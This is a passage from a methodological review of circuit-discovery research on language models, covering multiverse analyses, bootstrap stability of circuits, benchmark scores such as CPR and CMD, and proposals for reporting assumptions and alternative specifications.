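That conclusion is too strong for the smallest and largest circuits. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. IOI has two candidate names, so a circuit with 51% accuracy is practically guessing. If two such circuits have a kappa near zero, they guess differently, which is not evidence that the model has two ways of solving the task. Circuits of 10 edges make up a third of the pool, so they strongly influence the overall value.

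With large circuits, kappa depends almost entirely on rare mistakes. Suppose two circuits are each right on 950 of 1,000 prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share two or three of them, agree on about 905 prompts, and have a kappa of about 0. Yet they may solve the roughly 900 prompts they both get right in the same way. The few mistakes could come from borderline prompts, where a tiny disturbance can change whether the answer is right.

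Between these extremes, kappa is more informative. Two circuits that are right 75% of the time and contain the same incomplete mechanism should fail on many of the same prompts. Mahale found that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, which is some evidence against equivalence for circuits in the middle of the range. Comparing the two circuits' logit differences prompt by prompt would be a better test, since it doesn't reduce each answer to right or wrong.

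*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reached the opposite conclusion under different conditions. Its 75 main circuits came from one search method and one kind of ablation and differed mainly in prompt wording, though the study also repeated its core analysis with two other search methods and tried other ablations. Its circuits also worked. Each one outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges, and in models with at least 160 million parameters each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Moving the pruning threshold up or down a step changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the added edges transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. Circuits may well be interchangeable when the method stays fixed but not when the measured quantity and the ablation change. Testing this would require running transfer tests on Mahale's specifications,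 leaving out the circuits that can't do the task.

### Are all specifications equally good?

A multiverse analysis can also exaggerate disagreement by including analyses that nobody should run. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, describe a researcher who treats five choices between two options as arbitrary, although one option is clearly better each time. Only 1 of the 32 resulting analyses uses the better option every time, and the other 31 can hide a real effect.

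They recommend sorting the choices first. Some options are truly equivalent, some are better than others or measure different effects, and sometimes there isn't enough information to tell. Applied to circuits, this might look as follows:

| Relation between the options | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Random seeds; which common names to use | Vary them and pool the results |
| One is better | Averages over many sentences instead of seven | Keep only the better one |
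| They answer different questions | Zero ablation or averages over similar sentences | Analyse each separately |
| Unclear | Adding up edge scores or taking their median | Vary them, but treat the result as exploratory |

Mahale required every option to come from a published implementation. This prevents cherry-picking, but a published option may not suit every question. For instance, KL divergence and logit difference measure different things, as do several of the ablations. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn that a multiverse which mixes research questions adds uncertainty about the question to uncertainty about the answer. They accept such a mixture if the aim is to criticise a practice, since researchers could have chosen any of those questions.

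The 73.2% disagreement rate seems to be good evidence that a claim about GPT-2 small can depend on who does the analysis, which is what matters for a regulator. It is probably too high as an estimate of how uncertain we should be about where the model solves the IOI task. But differences in the question being asked can't explain all of the disagreement, because 59.4% of pairs disagreed even with the same measured quantity.

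The most common claim also isn't necessarily the most likely to be true. Assuming otherwise is a mistake that Rohrer and colleagues discuss as the "illusion of probability". If a library has four slightly different search objectives and one very different one, the four similar objectives will produce four times as many specifications as the other, however good they are. So the fact that 41.1% of specifications agreed on early layers and many parts doesn't mean that this claim has a 41.1% probability of being correct.

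A test can also leave out defensible options. Mahale's software did not offer optimal ablation, and Mahale argues that the real flip rate for the field must therefore be at least 73.2%. This doesn't follow, because adding specifications that lead to a new claim would raise the flip rate, but adding ones that all lead to the most common claim would lower it.

### The same analysis on different prompts

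Even with every choice fixed, a finding can change depending on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much of this variation comes from the model and how much from the methods. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of each edge for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

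Méloux and colleagues conclude that this makes averages over a dataset unreliable, but that depends on the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. Most averages are then reasonably accurate. But if the researcher keeps only edges with scores above a cutoff, and many scores are close to it, small errors can determine which of those edges are included in the circuit.

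They measured this with bootstrapping. From the original dataset, they drew 100 new ones of the same size, in which some prompts occurred several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. These are the average overlaps between circuits, for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Change | Average overlap |
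|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, which is odd because averages should, in theory, vary about equally between bootstrap samples and between new samples of the same size. Some of the gap may come from differences between the datasets, and the paraphrasing figure leaves out subject-verb agreement.

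Changing the method had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings on the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with three edges in common. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts, so two mostly different circuits worked about equally well. The circuits for IOI had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between these circuits are not very informative, because none of them reproduces the model's behaviour well.

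A better estimate can reduce some of the variation. Where integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, Wu and colleagues multiply each slope by the change that happens in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x_k} \left(a_{k+1} - a_k\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $x_k$ is the input at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the slope is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The new score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, which is the true effect. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by the total change of 2, which gives 1. When Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients.

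But better estimates can't remove differences that are in the model. Wu and colleagues also searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This seems to contradict the high overlap for paraphrases in the table. One possible reason is that averaging over a mixed dataset blends the circuits for several templates, and the blend can be stable even if no template uses all of it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore groups prompts that the model seems to process in similar ways and searches for a circuit in each group.

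Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share at least 89 edges to meet this threshold. This measure gives a weak edge at the cutoff the same weight as the most important edge in the circuit, so an unstable circuit may still have a stable core. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to isolate this core by keeping only components that remain when parts of the data are repeatedly deleted.

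### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these methods. For a small model, it is feasible to do all of it.

1. Write down the claim, and the rule that decides which circuits support it, before running the analysis.
2. List the choices and their defensible options. Remove options that are clearly worse, and set up a separate audit for each different question.
3. Decide how well a circuit must work to count, for example that it must recover most of the behaviour and outperform 100 random circuits of the same size. Keep a count of the failures for each option.
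4. Run every combination, or a random sample if there are too many. With 200 random specifications, the estimated share that supports the claim is accurate to about 7 percentage points either way.
5. Calculate that share and the flip rate. Repeat the calculation with each choice held fixed in turn, and with circuit size held fixed.
6. Apply the same rule to random circuits of the same sizes. If they lead to the claim just as often, the claim doesn't depend on what the search found.
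7. Choose one specification and repeat it on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts.
8. If specifications disagree, test their circuits on each other's prompts and compare their logit differences. This helps separate different descriptions of one mechanism from different mechanisms.

The computation required is a serious obstacle for larger models. Extracting the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

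Some checks need almost no extra computing. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) calculates the strength of all edges once and then prunes the same graph under many threshold settings. Each edge gets a stability score, the share of settings under which it remains, so an edge that survives 6 of 9 settings scores 0.67. Edges that score 1 form the core, other edges that score at least 0.5 are possible additions, and the rest count as noise. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this added 5.5% to the time for a single analysis. Parekh also patched the parts in the core with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as patching every part that remained under any setting, compared with 20% for the same number of random parts.

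If the settings only get stricter, each circuit can contain the next smaller one. The edges common to all of them are then just the smallest circuit, so the comparison adds nothing. Parekh avoids this by combining a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and the reverse. The score measures only robustness to the choice of threshold, so an edge with a perfect score could still disappear under a different ablation.

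Bootstrapping can also take almost no extra compute. If an attribution method scores each edge on each prompt and then averages the scores, the researcher can store the individual scores and resample them without running the model again. This doesn't work for searches that remove edges one by one, because each removal depends on the earlier ones.

For the choices that require new runs, a researcher can change one at a time. With seven choices and three options each, this takes 15 runs (one with the original specification and two for each choice), whereas testing every combination would take 2,187. This method misses cases in which two changes matter only together, so it is worth adding about 20 random combinations. If all 20 support the claim, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all the combinations contradict it. If several contradict it, the researcher can narrow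 the claim or use the remaining compute to test the choices that seem responsible.

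## What should a paper report about its choices?

Readers can judge how much a finding depends on its author's choices only if the paper reports those choices and the alternatives. A paper should also state the assumptions needed to get from a measured effect to a causal claim such as "this head makes the model pick the right name". Interpretability papers rarely state these assumptions in one place. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

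### The audit

The ten papers cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and include the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues. One person coded them on four questions. Two people then independently coded a larger sample of 30 papers on the same questions. The last two columns show how often these two agreed, before and after correcting for chance:

| Question | Ten papers | Agreement on the 30 | Kappa |
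|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | 0 with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 0 in their own section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether they could be false? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score take the place of assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

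Both coders also found no section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and area of research. Abstracts don't list a paper's sections, so the coders could hardly have found one. The count of 0 out of 30 therefore adds little to the count of 0 out of 10, which is based on the papers' main text. Lin and Liu picked those ten papers by hand, and they say that neither sample shows how common the problem is in the field.

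The coders disagreed most about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partly stating assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, because clear statements would be easy to code. It could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts give too little information. Depending on how the disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions.

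### Validating a result and identifying a cause

Lin and Liu's complaint is that "validation is not identification." A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened, but to identify a cause, researchers also need assumptions that rule out other explanations of the same score. Economists routinely state such assumptions when they make causal claims.

If patching a direction lowers the logit difference by 40%, the patch has an effect. To conclude that the model normally uses the direction, we must also assume that the patch did not activate an otherwise inactive pathway. A larger effect would not make that assumption safer, as the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP showed.

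The first three columns here follow Lin and Liu, and the last gives one possible check:

| Method | Usual score | Untested assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The patch does not work through an idle or parallel pathway | Patch the whole component too |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | The dictionary contains the model's own basic features | Train dictionaries with other sizes and seeds |
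| Alignment search | Share of interventions with the predicted answer | The search found a match and did not construct one | Repeat the search with that component randomised |
| Ablating a neuron found by probing | Fall in performance | The neuron holds all of the concept | Ablate larger groups |

### Proposals for disclosure

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

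1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a result that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

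Lin and Liu would have Wang and colleagues' paper on the IOI circuit state that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The list is sensible but benefits from hindsight. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year after that paper. Requiring such statements mostly catches problems that someone has already described, but it would still be useful now because researchers have described quite a few.

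Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping all patching results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each measured quantity. Agreement between columns is stronger evidence than any single column. The comparison works best when the quantities have different weaknesses, as logit difference and log probability do. When the columns disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

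Lan and colleagues propose a new platform for researchers to review each other's work, partly because of the dispute over how networks multiply permutations. Replications, failed attempts and criticisms often end up in forum comments and chat servers, where newcomers can't find them. The platform would collect them next to the claims they concern. Users would also write and revise guidelines there, and software would trace each claim to the plots and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption proved false, people following the claim would get a warning. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users, so nobody knows whether researchers would do the work.

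They illustrate the idea with an imagined audit of a hospital's model, which labels short patient descriptions as urgent if they suggest a heart attack. A study has used activation patching to find the components responsible for this label. The auditors check the prompts, the corruption and the baselines, and they reproduce the main plots. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the components have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study.

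They are right that the study doesn't show how the model decides between the two labels. But the components may affect how often the model writes "urgent", for example by making both labels more likely relative to other words. The authors could have made that narrower claim from the start if they had reported both columns.

### Fixing the score in advance

A benchmark can fix these choices once for everyone, instead of each paper having to explain its own. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks, the models and the corrupted version of every prompt, and kept a private test set. They also fixed the measured quantity, *m*, as the logit difference, but noted that "No choice of *m* is perfect" because the quantity partly defines the task.

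MIB scores a method by the circuits it finds at many sizes, so that nobody can gain by picking a convenient threshold. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

$$CPR = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines.

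To compare circuits made of different units, MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as the matching fraction of them, so one of 768 neurons in a component with 100 outgoing edges counts as 0.13 edges. Circuits made of whole components do poorly under this rule, probably because each component counts as so many edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one attribution method had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.27 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges, and part of that gap comes from how MIB counts size.

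The benchmark makes methods much easier to compare, but the integrals give most of the weight to large circuits. With these ten sizes, circuits with at most 2% of the edges determine 3.4% of the score, while the circuit with half of the edges and the full model together determine 65%. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75. A CMD of 0.3 is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale where useless circuits score 1.

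The best method can also depend on the score used. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, different teams had the strongest results on CPR and CMD. For multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, one submission did better than plain edge attribution patching on CPR (1.22 against 1.00) but much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.09).

The two scores in such tables don't always describe the same circuits. It follows from the formulas that

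$$CMD \geq |1 - CPR|$$

Anyone quoting both CPR and CMD should say how they selected the circuits for each score. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, for example, one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. Circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.2, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits. Presumably one set contains the edges with the most positive effects, and the other contains the edges with the largest effects of either sign.

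Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise the weight given to large circuits and use a logarithmic scale of size instead. They also measure two things that faithfulness leaves out. "Kill" is the performance lost when researchers patch the circuit, as a share of what is lost when they patch every candidate part. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. If patching a circuit destroys 90% of the performance on its own task and an average of 50% on others, its net score is 0.4, which suggests that many of its parts are general-purpose.

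On MIB's public test set, their search method beat a rival, MAttr, on kill, net and CMD. They do not claim to beat it on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that overshoot the full model, as MAttr's circuits do on IOI. Their method usually trains on the same kind of effect that kill measures, so its good kill score is partly to be expected.

Faithfulness can rank a circuit above another of the same size that does better on a separate test of behaviour with held-out data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) calls this misranking. Even if researchers all used the same measured quantity, they could still reach conflicting claims, as most pairs of specifications did in Mahale's study.

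### Raising a score without a better explanation

Once a score becomes a standard, people try to improve it, and this doesn't always improve the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed this for explanations that highlight the words behind a classifier's decision. Two common scores compare the classifier's confidence in its answer on different parts of the text:

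$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{highlighted words}) - p(\text{full text})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{remaining words})$$

If a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Hsia and colleagues raised the scores by putting a wrapper around the classifier:

1. Train a detector to tell full reviews from highlighted words alone and from reviews with those words removed.
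2. Pass full reviews to the original classifier, so that its predictions and explanations stay the same.
3. For highlighted words alone, report 100% confidence in the original answer. For the remaining words, report 0%.

With the wrapper, one method's comprehensiveness score on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without the wrapper.

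One proposed safeguard, which also failed, uses a separately trained model to check whether the highlighted words support the answer or merely encode it. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's answer and highlighted the ten words in the review that were most typical of that answer in the training data. The checking model got 83.7% right, close to the classifier's 92.5%, so the highlighting passed even though it ignored how the classifier had reached its answer.

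Nobody studying GPT-2 would add such a wrapper, so this is not evidence that published circuit scores are inflated. But those scores have the same weakness, because they also depend on how a model behaves in conditions that never occur in normal use. The more realistic risk is that a search picks circuits that happen to do well under the test's ablation. Hsia and colleagues accept optimising a score, but they think a good benchmark is one where serious efforts to raise the score have to bring real progress, as efforts to reduce errors on the ImageNet image collection did. CPR meets this standard for someone looking for parts that help with a task, but not for someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model.

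### A short template

A specification takes little space to report. *CircuitKIT* gives its default in one sentence: logit difference, 256 examples to find a circuit and 256 to evaluate it, a sparsity of 0.3, and random seed 42. A paper also needs to report what happened under other specifications. This template is filled in for an invented claim about an attention head:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
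| Claim | Head 9.4 carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. |
| Model | 1 billion parameters, 512 attention heads, released in 2026 |
| Main specification | Logit difference between the two verb forms; one head ablated at a time, using its average over singular and plural sentences; 500 sentences like "The parents near the car"; effects averaged over sentences; a head counts if it is among the five with the largest effects |
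| Alternatives run | Log probability of the right form; values from the same sentence with the other number; sentences with nothing between subject and verb, or with a relative clause ("The parents that the driver saw"); a cutoff of 25 heads |
| Share that agree | 17 of 24 combinations (71%); no run failed |
| Cases that reverse it | 7 of the 8 combinations with a relative clause |
| Main assumption and test | Later heads do not compensate when this head is ablated. Holding them at their normal outputs hardly changes the effect for any kind of sentence. |
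| Wording supported | When the verb follows its subject directly or after a prepositional phrase, head 9.4 is one of the five heads that matter most for choosing between the singular and plural forms. |

The share of results that agree is the easiest entry to misread. It would be 100% if the researcher had left out relative clauses, and 48% if they had added two more kinds of relative clause and found the same result for each. The head would be the same in all three cases, so readers learn more from the list of reversals than from the percentage.

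The table should include failed runs because leaving them out can distort a claim's share of the results. In Mahale's study, 78% of the specifications that measured sufficiency produced no claim, compared with 0.3% of those that measured comprehensiveness. Specifications that measured comprehensiveness therefore made up about half of the remaining results. The most common claim came from 41% of the specifications that produced a claim, but only 20% of all those that ran.

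Mahale also suggests that when a company files evidence with a regulator, a minimum share of specifications should lead to the same claim. Even the most lenient version sets this minimum at 80%. A fixed minimum makes sense if the regulator also fixes the list of specifications. If authors choose their own alternatives, a fixed minimum would reward them for choosing ones likely to support their claim.

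### Cost, checklists and early standards

The compute needed for such a report depends on which choices vary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that calculating another quantity takes little compute compared with running the model. In the invented example, changing the measured quantity or the cutoff needs no new runs, so the 24 combinations take six passes over the heads, plus the test of the assumption. That is practical for a small model. For a large one, a paper could vary one choice at a time and state that it did not test the combinations.

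Checking what a paper reports also takes a lot of time. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked experts to check 30 pieces of interpretability research by running the code, which took 2.2 hours each on average. An AI evaluator was faster, caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified, and found 51 issues they had missed. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, but AI agents had produced 20 of the 30, so this is not the rate for published papers.

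These results also support the worry that checklists create false rigour. An evaluator that read only the final report agreed with the experts far less often than one that could run the code. In one project, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on replication, and the evaluator traced the gap to the original analysis, which used only some of the examples. A carefully completed template could have contained the wrong number. Bai and colleagues had the impression that their evaluator found more problems without a checklist because it explored more freely. Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests. A template is therefore most useful if it comes with the code and the result of every run, so that readers can recompute the share.

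Another objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines can be minimal and open to revision, and that basic methods such as activation patching will probably last even as details change. Biologists, for example, agreed in 2001 on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

The danger seems greater for standards that fix what to measure than for rules about what to disclose. If everyone has to optimise CMD with one set of corrupted prompts, methods suited to other questions will look worse than they are. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" and intend to update it, which reduces this risk but makes old and new scores harder to compare. A disclosure rule leaves researchers free to use a new measure as long as they say what it is and what happened with the old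 one. Lin and Liu's full protocol may be too demanding for exploratory work, where researchers often don't yet know which assumptions matter. An exploratory paper could leave the entry for assumptions open and describe its finding as an association.
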